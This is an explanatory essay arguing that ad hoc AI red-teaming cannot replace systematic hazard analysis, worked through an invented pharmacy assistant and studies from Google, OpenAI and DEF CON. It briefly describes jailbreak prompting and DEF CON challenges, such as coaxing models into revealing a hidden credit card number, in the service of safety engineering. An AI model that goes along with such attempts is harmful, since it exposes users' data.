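# Ad hoc AI red-teaming as a substitute for systematic hazard analysis

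## What red-teaming and hazard analysis are

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The testers may be people, other AI models or both. They mostly write prompts that might draw out a slur, a recipe for a poison or a stranger's personal data, and record the system's responses. Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, which is applied to aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. An analyst starts from a description of a system and its use, then follows a documented method to derive the ways the system can cause outcomes that the people responsible for it will not accept.

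AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, and some safety engineers object that developers cite it as proof of safety when that proof should come from hazard analysis. This objection is hard to judge without knowing what each practice is for, and the word "red-teaming" has changed meaning over time.

### Red-teaming from war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop game. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

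In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board advised the US Secretary of Defense to think of red teams as doing more than playing the enemy. A team could act as a surrogate adversary, as a devil's advocate against the organisation's own assumptions, or as a source of judgement from outside the usual channels. One of the longest-running examples is a Navy programme that began in the early 1970s to look for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. Its staff had stable funding, access to the details of the submarines and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme's own management. The Board found a mixed record elsewhere, and its members said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves. Two decades later, Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of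 AI red-teaming was often vague too.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red cell" for a team that adopts an adversary's viewpoint, and uses "red teaming" for the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to improve a decision or a product. By these definitions, most teams that computer security people call red teams are red cells.

Computer security adopted the simulated adversary from red-teaming but left out most of the rest of the practice. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, formed red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. Its best-known exercise was Eligible Receiver 97. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes from declassified documents how an NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces and used off-the-shelf equipment to get far enough into Defense Department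 networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The team's chief targeting officer said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it had. The exercise tested whether anybody noticed the attack and who had the authority to respond, as much as it tested the machines. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command. By then a real intrusion had confirmed some of the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system, according to a military briefing in the National Security Archive's collection.

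The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

AI red-teaming no longer includes a team of defenders. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people tried to make eight large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text) misbehave, for instance by getting them to keep giving a wrong answer to a sum or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that this sort of red-teaming might involve no hacking. Participants wrote prompts, many of them jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). After the following year's conference, CSET (2024) reported that "AI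 red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt, and warned that this and the older kind of red-teaming cannot replace each other because they assess different things.

The concern had also shifted from security toward safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, uses safety engineers' usual distinction, in which security protects a system from its surroundings and safety protects the surroundings from the system. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is mostly exploring harm that the system could do to others, so "red-teaming" here is a security term applied to a safety question.

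Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for testing what they have already built, whereas red teams originally challenged a plan while it could still change. Their description fits the military planning tradition, but the criticism is less fair to AI in particular, since security red teams have been attacking finished, working networks since before Eligible Receiver.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

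People often use "red-teaming" loosely for any test that sounds hostile. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, distinguishes three security practices that customers tend to confuse, and AI developers have added others.

| Activity | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run automated checks for known weaknesses | Which known weaknesses are present |
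| Penetration test | Exploit weaknesses in a system | How far an attacker could get |
| Security red team exercise | Imitate a particular kind of adversary against a working organisation | Whether the organisation detects and withstands the attack |
| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of tasks to a model and score the answers | How the model compares with others on those tasks |
| Stress test | Feed a system extreme or unusual inputs | Where its behaviour breaks down |
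| AI red-teaming | Probe for harmful or unwanted behaviour, usually adapting as they go | Examples of that behaviour |

Khlaaf thinks most AI red-teaming would be better called stress testing, or boundary testing. The main difference is that a stress tester doesn't have to imagine an opponent, and can feed in garbled text without supposing that anyone meant harm by it. Red-teaming can also turn into benchmarking, as when a red team saves its successful prompts and reruns them on every new model.

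### Hazard, risk and safety in a microwave oven

Safety engineers use a few words more strictly than other people do. A microwave oven, which heats food with radiation that would also heat a hand, illustrates the difference.

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system will not accept. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives injury, property damage, pollution and leaked information as examples. For the oven, one loss is a burned user. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the oven emitting microwaves while its door is open. This is a hazard even if the kitchen is empty and nobody gets hurt. Leveson and Thomas define hazards this way because designers can control the door but not where people stand. A broken latch is a cause of the hazard, and they warn beginners not to list causes as hazards because doing so narrows the search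 too soon.

The international standards bodies use the word "hazard" more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, so the microwaves in a microwave oven are a hazard even when the door is shut. The narrower sense suits hazard analysis better because designers can't eliminate the microwaves from the oven.

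Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society, and ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk above that level. A safe oven therefore still carries some risk. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called residual risk, and calling the oven safe means claiming that its residual risk is tolerable.

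Regulators have to turn such judgements into something a manufacturer can measure. According to *Microwave Ovens*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an oven may leak at most 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, about two inches from its surface, at any time in its life. The limit allows some leakage, but the FDA describes it as far below the level known to harm people. Every oven must also have two independent interlocks, which cut off the microwaves when the door opens, and a monitor that stops the oven if one or both interlocks fail.

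Engineers have several established methods of hazard analysis, and each gives them a different way into the same oven:

- In fault tree analysis they start from one unwanted event, such as microwaves with the door open, and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) they take each part in turn, such as a door switch, and ask how it can fail and what would follow.
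- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) they take each intended function and ask what happens if it deviates, for instance if the power cuts out too late.
- In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) they look for unsafe commands and missing feedback between the parts of a system, with software and people among the parts: a control panel, say, that orders heating without any signal that the door is shut.

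The process may end with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the oven might include the claim that no user will be exposed to radiation above the limit, the argument that the microwaves stop as long as any one of the three devices works, and test results for each device. Oven makers produce something more modest, a product report that they must file with the FDA before selling a model whose radiation safety differs significantly from that of earlier models.

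### Why software failures are systematic

The argument for the oven's three devices depends on how they fail. Suppose wear makes each of the two interlocks fail on one door opening in 10,000 (an invented figure), and the two fail independently. The chance that both fail on the same opening is then 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Engineers call such failures random. They can measure the failure rate on a large batch of switches and make the oven safer by adding another switch.

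Now suppose that somebody on the production line connects the wires so that the current bypasses both interlocks. Both switches work, but the oven runs with its door open every time. The one-in-100-million figure no longer applies, because a single mistake has defeated both devices. HHS's *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* is a government notice about this fault. Such a failure is systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause, recurs whenever the same conditions do, and goes away only when someone changes the design or the manufacturing process.

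All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same data at the same time. The fault is present from the time someone writes the code, though a user who sees the program crash once a month may put it down to chance.

Some losses happen without any part failing. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. A part-by-part analysis of how often each component breaks would have missed this. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper from the MIT group behind STPA, losses in which every component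 works as designed are growing in number and importance. The group has an interest in promoting its own method, but the lander is a strong example of such a loss.

Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer only once in fifty tries. But that rate comes from the model's training and safeguards, and every copy with the same settings shares it. Testers can estimate the rate for one prompt by repeating it, as the organisers at DEF CON 2024 required, but they have no such estimate for a prompt that nobody has tried. Khlaaf, who favours hazard analysis, acknowledges a difficulty in applying it to AI. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the careful engineering that limits failures in ordinary software does not carry over. Nobody can yet quantify an AI system's failures as engineers do for a switch,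 so hazard analysts who turn to AI have to work without those numbers.

### Searching and deriving

Red-teamers search a built system for failures. Each failure they find is a specific output that a specific input produced on a specific version of the system. A single instance proves that the failure can happen, even if the designers believed it couldn't.

Hazard analysts reason in the other direction, from unacceptable outcomes and a description of the system to requirements. They can begin before anything is built, and Leveson and Thomas start at the concept stage, when the design is still easy to change. Turning a hazard into a requirement is almost mechanical, since the analyst negates the sentence that describes the hazard. "The oven emits microwaves while the door is open" becomes "the oven must not emit microwaves while the door is open", and the designers then decide how to achieve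 it.

A pharmacy chain might plan an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. Before the chain chooses a model, its analysts can write down that an injured patient is a loss, that the assistant stating a wrong dose is a hazard, and that the design must prevent or catch wrong doses. Their list can be no better than their description of the system, and it doesn't show whether the finished assistant meets the requirements. Red-teamers need a working system to test. Once they have one, they may find within an hour that a customer who misspells one drug gets the dose for another, which nobody had anticipated, but what they find depends on which inputs they happen to try.

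How much that last point matters depends on how the testers chose where to look. Red-teaming is ad hoc when what to test, how much to test and when to stop depend on the testers' judgement and the time available rather than on a stated method. It can be ad hoc even when it is skilled or large in scale. A toxicologist who spends a week following her instincts is doing ad hoc red-teaming, and so is a company that uses one model to send a million prompts to another without first deciding what the prompts should cover or when to stop.

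Red-teaming is used as a substitute for hazard analysis when someone cites it as grounds for calling a system acceptably safe, although no one has analyzed which hazards the system has and what would control them. A company that red-teams its assistant, fixes the problems it finds and claims only to have done that is not making this substitution.

A team can use both red-teaming and hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas note that engineers can derive test cases from an STPA, so analysts can give red-teamers a set of conditions to try to bring about. Majumdar and colleagues also want red-teaming to be part of a larger, coordinated risk effort that starts before model development. Red-teaming findings can also inform the hazard analysis. For example, the pharmacy's analysts would add the misspelled drug name as a new cause of a hazard already on their list, and write a requirement for what the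 assistant must do when it cannot match a name.

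## A hazard analysis of one AI assistant, step by step

Safety engineers who object to ad hoc red-teaming want developers to do a hazard analysis first. The pharmacy chain's assistant is simple enough to analyze in full. The chain and all its figures are invented. The assistant answers patients' questions about their medicines in the chain's phone app, reorders repeat prescriptions, and hands the conversation to a pharmacist when it can't handle a question. An outside supplier provides the language model.

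The chain's analysts use STPA, but before they begin they write down where the assistant has to work.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system should work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers of other AI systems should write one too, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess all their risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than certifying vehicles in general. The idea is easier to apply to a product like the pharmacy's than to a model sold for any purpose.

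Khlaaf's version has five categories, which the chain's analysts might fill in like this:

| Khlaaf's category | The chain's entry |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health: questions about medicines the patient already takes, and repeat orders for them. No diagnosis, new prescriptions or emergencies |
| Users and agents | Registered patients, the pharmacist on duty, the doctors who change prescriptions, the model's supplier |
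| Vector (the surfaces where a hazard can arise) | The chat window, a copy of each patient's medication record, the chain's medicine leaflets, the link to the ordering system |
| Protected characteristics | Adults only; English only; pregnant patients always go to a pharmacist; the chat must work with a screen reader |
| Assets | Patient records, stock, money, pharmacists' time |

Khlaaf thinks assessors should go through every subcategory, including those that look harmless, and consider how they interact. Even the "English only" entry, which looks like a small restriction, raises the question of what happens when a patient types the Polish brand name of a drug into the chat.

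To complete the entry for users, the chain must also define its pharmacists' role. Khlaaf warns that developers often put a "human in the loop" without specifying the human's role, which obscures the risks. The chain's pharmacists handle the conversations that the assistant hands over. Routine repeat orders go straight to a packing centre, where staff check that each box matches its order but not whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

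The next step in Khlaaf's framework is a table of hazards, with the five categories as columns. The framework also includes STPA among the further techniques developers need for problems that arise between the parts of a system. The chain's analysts now turn to STPA.

### Losses and hazards

STPA has four stages, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out for AI developers. In the first stage the analysts agree on the losses with the people responsible for the system. The chain settles on three:

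- L1: A patient suffers an injury or dies.
- L2: A patient's health information reaches someone who should not have it.
- L3: The chain loses its licence to dispense.

The analysts then list the hazards, and note which losses each one could lead to:

- H1: A patient is receiving a drug or a strength that no current prescription covers (L1, L3).
- H2: A patient has run out of a drug that they should be taking (L1).
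- H3: A patient has wrong information about how to take a medicine (L1).
- H4: A patient with urgent symptoms is waiting for help that nobody is giving (L1, L3).
- H5: Someone other than the patient can read the patient's record (L2, L3).

None of these entries mentions the model, a prompt or a bug. The codes let the analysts trace every later finding back to a loss and see which findings to revisit when the design changes. Mylius counts this traceability as a benefit of STPA even for a company whose methods already find the right hazards.

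### The control structure

In the second stage, the analysts draw the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to another part of the system and receives feedback about that part's condition. Google, whose reliability engineers have adopted STPA, borrows the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby's list of what any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and a way to observe it.

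For reorders, the assistant's goal is to get patients their prescribed drugs on time, and it acts by placing orders. Its model is a list of each patient's current prescriptions. It receives a copy of the medication records from the chain at two o'clock every morning and cannot observe the live records.

| Controller | Command | Sent to | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Request a repeat | Assistant | Confirmation in the chat |
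| Assistant | Place order | Ordering system | "Accepted" or "out of stock" |
| Assistant | Hand over | Pharmacist | None |
| Pharmacist | Change or stop an order | Ordering system | List of open orders |
| Pharmacist | Correct an entry | Records | The live record |

Doctors outside the chain also change the live record, at any hour of the day.

The analysts already have one finding, from the row with no feedback. The assistant receives no signal that a pharmacist has picked up a conversation, so it may tell a patient that help is coming when the pharmacist is at lunch. Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that it is common to find such a gap this early. Most software developers design the command path carefully and spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. In one Google analysis, a diagram with four boxes was enough to show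 that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

Software engineers more often draw dataflow diagrams, which show what passes between programs but don't distinguish commands from feedback. These diagrams become unreadable for large systems. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, though Holthaus found that people struggle to learn in a two-day course how much detail to leave out.

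### Unsafe control actions

An order for tablets is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. In the third stage the analysts take each command in turn and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA gives them four headings: the command is missing, it is wrong for the situation, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. This is what they might write for the assistant's two commands:

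| Heading | "Place order" | "Hand over" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not reorder an epilepsy drug for a patient who has asked for it and has two days' supply left (H2) | The assistant answers by itself when a patient reports a swollen face after a new tablet (H4) |
| Given, and unsafe | The assistant orders a drug that the patient's doctor has cancelled (H1) | The assistant hands an urgent case to a branch that has closed for the night (H4) |
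| Wrong time or order | The assistant places an order before the pharmacist has answered the patient's question about the dose (H1) | The assistant hands over only after it has given its own advice on a double dose (H3) |
| Wrong duration | The assistant keeps a monthly order running after the last repeat that the doctor authorised (H1) | The assistant closes the handover when the patient goes quiet, before a pharmacist has joined (H4) |

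A reviewer can quickly see from the table whether the analysts have considered each heading for each command, which is hard to see from chat transcripts. But a cell with one entry may still be incomplete. The assistant could also order the right drug in the wrong strength, or for the wrong member of a family that shares a phone. The headings make the analysts less likely to overlook a whole type of error, but finding the errors within each type still depends on what the analysts know about pharmacies.

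Mylius suggests narrowing the work at this stage by following up only the unsafe actions in the table that lead to the losses people care about most. The chain could postpone those that threaten only its licence. It would still need the whole control structure, because a cause of injury could be anywhere in it.

### A cancelled drug

The fourth stage is the search for loss scenarios, which are the chains of causes behind an unsafe action or behind a command that doesn't have its intended effect. Google sorts them into four types. For the hazard that a patient receives a drug their doctor has cancelled, the analysts find one of each:

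- The controller behaves wrongly. The record is correct, but the model confuses two drugs with similar names.
- The controller receives wrong feedback or none. The assistant's copy of the record is out of date.
- The command never arrives. The assistant tells the ordering system to stop a monthly order, and a network fault loses the message.
- The controlled part behaves wrongly. The ordering system receives the message and sends the drug anyway.

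The analysts then work through a scenario in which the assistant relies on the out-of-date copy. At 10 a.m. on Monday, a doctor switches a patient from warfarin to apixaban, another blood thinner. The live record shows the change at once. At 4 p.m. the patient asks the assistant for "my usual tablets". The assistant reads the copy from 2 a.m. that day, which still lists warfarin, and orders it. Staff at the packing centre check that the box contains warfarin, and it does. The patient, who has not understood that apixaban replaces warfarin, takes both and risks a serious bleed.

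Every part of the system worked as designed. The nightly copy ran on schedule, the model read it correctly, and the packers made the check their job requires. If the assistant handles 20,000 reorders a day, and in one case in 5,000 a doctor has cancelled the drug since the last copy, the chain sends out four orders a day for cancelled drugs.

Red-teamers who only prompt the model would probably miss this. They would see an order that matches the record, so the output would look correct. Their test patients would most likely have made-up records that no doctor ever changes. A tester with access to the whole system could find the flaw by cancelling a prescription halfway through a conversation, but would first need a reason to try it. The flaw is in the connection between the records and the assistant, so a better model would make the same mistake.

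Google had a similar failure in 2021. One of its programs monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses, and cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice that a cut was pending. The cut then caused a significant outage. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program's calculations but had understood the input data less well. Google uses the case to teach STPA, but its account leaves unclear whether the analysis came before or after the outage. The case is therefore better evidence that stale or wrong feedback causes real losses than that STPA catches such feedback in time.

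### From the scenario to a requirement and a test

Negating the unsafe action gives the pharmacy a general requirement: the assistant must not order a drug whose prescription a doctor has cancelled. This is true but not much use to a programmer. The scenario lets the analysts be more specific:

*The ordering system must reject an order from the assistant unless it has confirmed from the live record, within the previous minute, that the prescription is current. If it cannot confirm this, the request must go to a pharmacist.*

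The analysts put the check in the ordering system rather than in the model's instructions because a model may not always follow its instructions. Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule to every order.

A new requirement can create new hazards, so the analysts check it against the table of unsafe actions. If the live record goes down for an afternoon, every reorder goes to the pharmacists, and patients with urgent symptoms wait behind people reordering antacid (H4). The analysts add a second requirement, that urgent handovers go to the front of the queue.

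The test follows the scenario. A tester gives an imaginary patient a current prescription, lets the nightly copy run, cancels the prescription in the live record and asks the assistant for a repeat prescription. The system passes if the order log shows no new order and the request has reached a pharmacist. The tester judges the result from the log, not from the assistant's reply. The tester then runs the test again with different wordings, since the model's behaviour varies, and then with the live record disconnected.

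Some risk remains, because a doctor may cancel a drug in the minute between the check and the order, and the analysts can estimate that risk. The nightly copy is on average 12 hours, or 720 minutes, old when the assistant reads it. If cancellations and reorders fall evenly over the day, a gap of at most one minute reduces wrong orders by a factor of at least 720, from four a day to about two a year. Somebody at the chain has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

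### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI published an early hazard analysis of a language model, Codex, which wrote computer code from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) listed sources of hazard, such as the model's applications, design, legal position and economic effects, and ranked the hazards they found under each, but did not use STPA.

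They began by testing what Codex could do, which is an unusual first step. Analysts of a braking system already have a good idea of what brakes do and how they fail, but nobody knew this about a code-writing model. Codex handled two or three related variables fairly well and struggled with four or more. It produced no correct code for tasks that required several processes to run at once and stay coordinated.

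The analysts then defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined rating determines who has to act. A hazard rated 2B is unacceptable, and the company must stop and fix it. If it is rated 2C, senior management decides whether to accept the risk.

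One of their sample hazards is that Codex, when given buggy code, continues it with more bugs. They rated this hazard 2B and expected controls such as automatic code checkers and better documentation to lower it to 2C. They named red-teaming and human evaluation as the ways to verify the controls. Here, red-teaming only tests whether a particular safeguard works against a hazard that the analysts have already described.

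The ratings were expert judgements, because the analysts had too little data to calculate probabilities. Khlaaf and colleagues also say it was still an open question how far each control reduces the risk. Some ratings would hold only until the model improved. For example, the analysts thought it improbable that Codex would help someone build a weapons system, because it could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. They therefore called for continuous re-evaluation.

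The pharmacy could rate the cancelled-drug hazard on the same scale. A death is catastrophic, and four wrong orders a day are frequent, so the hazard starts at 1A and the chain may not launch. After the fix, two wrong orders a year might count as remote. The hazard would then be 1D, which still needs a decision from senior management.

A year later Khlaaf criticised the Codex analysis because headings such as "application" and "system design" are too general to help an analyst find particular hazards. The pharmacy example also shows this weakness. Khlaaf proposed the operational design domain as the remedy.

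### STPA and FMEA on image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and FMEA, the part-by-part method, to artists' use of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from typed descriptions. They gathered information through workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who had built, evaluated or managed such models. They applied each method at three points: the preparation of the training data, the combination of the model with its filters into a product, and the artist's use of that product. The lead author led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

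For the training data, FMEA found 22 ways a step could fail and STPA found 22 unsafe control actions. For the combined product, FMEA found 14 and STPA found 16. These totals don't show which method is better, because failed steps and unsafe control actions are different units, and the analysts examined only four of the six control actions in the training-data diagram.

With both methods, the analysts found a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter that removes non-English text may also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups would then get worse results. The analysts found problems between teams only with STPA, because they had drawn the teams as controllers in its diagram. For example, the ethics team might give its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build them. Nobody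 could find that delay by prompting the image generator, although its consequences might show up in the pictures.

These results only partly support Khlaaf's view that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Khlaaf argues that engineers designed it for parts that fail at random, and that it misses what happens between parts. The missing team problems support the second point. But FMEA still helped the analysts think about each step, even if its numerical likelihood scores mean little for a language or image model.

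Rismani and colleagues present their analyses as illustrations rather than complete studies. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they relied on interviews with developers instead of having the developers take part in the analyses.

### Google's pilot

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services, and its figures are the most useful for a manager wondering how much effort the method takes. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. According to Mylius, who cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas, the engineers found defects, and catching them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

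Even if both engineers had worked full-time, this would have been ten months of one person's work, which costs little compared with four major outages at a company of Google's size. But the claim is Google's own judgement about what would have happened, and analysts who already know about an outage may find its cause more easily. The pilot also had no comparison group, such as two other engineers who spent the same five months looking for defects in their usual way. Its subject was the reliability of software services, which has more to do with whether the pharmacy's records reach its assistant on time than with whether a model gives harmful answers.

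Google has since expanded the work. It reported in December 2024 that an analysis of one of its most complex systems takes some engineer-weeks, and that the analyses together have found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. It did not break the scenarios down by severity. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025), a summary of a Google engineer's conference talk, also describes design flaws that traditional methods missed, but gives no figures.

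Interest in STPA has not always led engineers to use it. Google's three-day STPA workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus reports that most of those who came enjoyed it but did not then try the method on their own systems. Google responded by recording short lessons with homework, so that engineers would finish the course with an analysis already under way. A pharmacy chain with no STPA expert on its staff should expect the same difficulty.

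### Whether STPA finds more than other methods

There is little evidence that STPA outperforms other methods on AI systems. Mylius used it to check a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of loss that the sketch did not state explicitly. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius worked from documents without access to a real system. Mylius therefore claims only that STPA can find causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find them too.

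In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students, in three groups of seven, apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA led to more safety requirements but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. Because they were beginners and the systems had no machine learning, the experiment is weak evidence of what professionals would find in a chatbot. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes in which STPA identified hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted. Leveson, who developed STPA, co-wrote the case study.

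None of these studies compared STPA with a red team working on the same AI system, the comparison that would most help a developer decide how to spend a month. The case for STPA over prompting therefore rests mainly on reasoning about which parts of a system each method examines. That reasoning is strong for flaws like the pharmacy's nightly copy but much weaker for flaws inside the model, because an analyst can write "the assistant states a wrong dose" without knowing which questions would make it do so.

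STPA is also less mechanical than its tables make it look. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) used it on vehicles that coordinate their driving, and found most of the method well structured and easy to follow. The exception was the search for the causes of unsafe actions. Although the analysts had lists of common causes, the paper describes this step as brainstorming until nobody could think of any more. Google's four types of scenario give analysts more structure, but the pharmacy's analysts would still have found the cancelled warfarin only if somebody in the room knew, or thought to ask, how often the chain copies its records.

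## The argument that red-teaming cannot stand in for hazard analysis

Suppose the pharmacy chain had skipped its hazard analysis and instead hired ten specialists to attack the assistant for two weeks. They find 40 problems, the chain fixes them, and its press office announces that the assistant is safe because experts have red-teamed it. Critics of ad hoc red-teaming would call this announcement unsupported. Their reasoning has four premises:

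1. To call a system safe is to say that the risk from its hazards, in a stated use, is tolerable.
2. Anyone who wants to support that claim needs a stated use, a list of hazards found by a method that others can examine, and a level of risk that counts as tolerable.
3. AI red-teaming, as people practise it now, supplies none of these.
4. Companies and governments nevertheless offer it as support for claims of safety.

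Those claims are therefore unsupported. The assistant may be as safe as the chain says, but the chain has given its patients no good reason to believe it.

The conclusion also depends on what the fourth premise means. If the chain has a full hazard analysis but mentions only the red-teaming in its press release, its claim has support that the public can't see. The argument works only against people who treat red-teaming alone as enough.

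### What the announcement leaves out

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes how engineers usually develop a system such as an autopilot. They write down what the autopilot should do, analyze how that could lead to harm in the plane's surroundings, and then set safety requirements that limit what it may do. Nuclear engineers also fix a "design basis", the worst external conditions that a plant must cope with.

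The chain's announcement contains nothing comparable. The chain doesn't say whether the specialists played patients asking about their own tablets or criminals looking for other people's records. Nobody can tell whether the 40 problems were nearly all of them or a small fraction, because nobody had listed what could go wrong. The chain also hasn't said how many wrong doses a year it would accept.

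The specialists' report is also not evidence about the cancelled warfarin prescription. If they only typed prompts, they would have written the same report whether or not the assistant read the live record.

### Borrowed words and false assurance

Khlaaf argues that the difference between red-teaming and stress testing matters. AI developers who prompt a model for harmful outputs and then adjust it have not measured its readiness for an attack, which a security red team would do. A customer who hears that the model was "red-teamed" may assume it was tested with the rigour of the older security practice, and be falsely assured.

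Khlaaf finds a similar confusion in the word "alignment", which AI researchers use for making a system follow human values and intentions. To a safety engineer, this describes what the system is supposed to do, and a system can do that and still hurt people. The pharmacy's assistant was doing what its designers intended when it ordered the warfarin. Testers who check only whether a model refuses the requests its designers want it to refuse can miss harm that results from the designers' intentions themselves.

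The misunderstanding also arises when everybody chooses their words carefully. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, gives the example "we will red-team this AI model for safety." The speaker is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but many listeners hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET describes red-teaming results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, and notes that they can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does.

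### The missing parts of a safety case

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply the argument to military uses of AI. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, engineers should measure a technology's risks and let society decide which to accept. A safety case comes after that decision and has to show that the system stays within the accepted level of risk.

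Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of mixing up these steps. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind framework that describes "safety cases with red-team validation", in which the developer bases a target for the model's robustness on a safety case. They object that a safety case can't produce the target it is supposed to show a system has met. They also object to developers replacing established methods such as HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA with red-teaming inside the safety case. Those methods identify the hazards, and the rest of the case is an argument about how the design controls them. They say red-teamers don't specify the context in which an output would be harmful, so red-teaming results can't show that a system meets a safety requirement.

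This partly conflicts with Khlaaf's earlier view that fault trees and FMEA don't suit AI. In 2023 Khlaaf objected mainly to using these methods on a model by itself, and accepted that they have a place within a wider analysis. A weapons system that contains a language model also has sensors, radios and power supplies, for which FMEA works well. But Khlaaf also acknowledged in 2023 that, for the model itself, replacements for the usual software engineering methods were missing or unfinished. The critics therefore have a stronger case that red-teaming can't replace hazard analysis than that the older methods are enough for it.

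Khlaaf and Myers West also claim that AI companies use talk of an arms race with China to lower the standards that weapons and infrastructure must meet. Their point about safety cases depends only on what a safety case is for, so a reader can accept it and still reject this political claim.

### Finished systems and the organisations behind them

Data & Society, a research institute, sent researchers to the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023. More than 2,200 people took part, in 50-minute slots. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), Friedler, Singh and colleagues report that participants worked on 21 challenges that the organisers had set in advance. The most popular challenge, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which more than 1,000 succeeded.

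This challenge worked well because everybody could agree on what counted as a failure. But the fixed list meant that participants couldn't report kinds of problems the organisers hadn't thought of, and some doubted that the exercise was red-teaming at all. Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is good at finding well-defined flaws but bad at settling contested questions, such as whether a system is fair. They also say it fails when an organisation wants a "seal of approval", because testers can assess a system only by the tests they give it.

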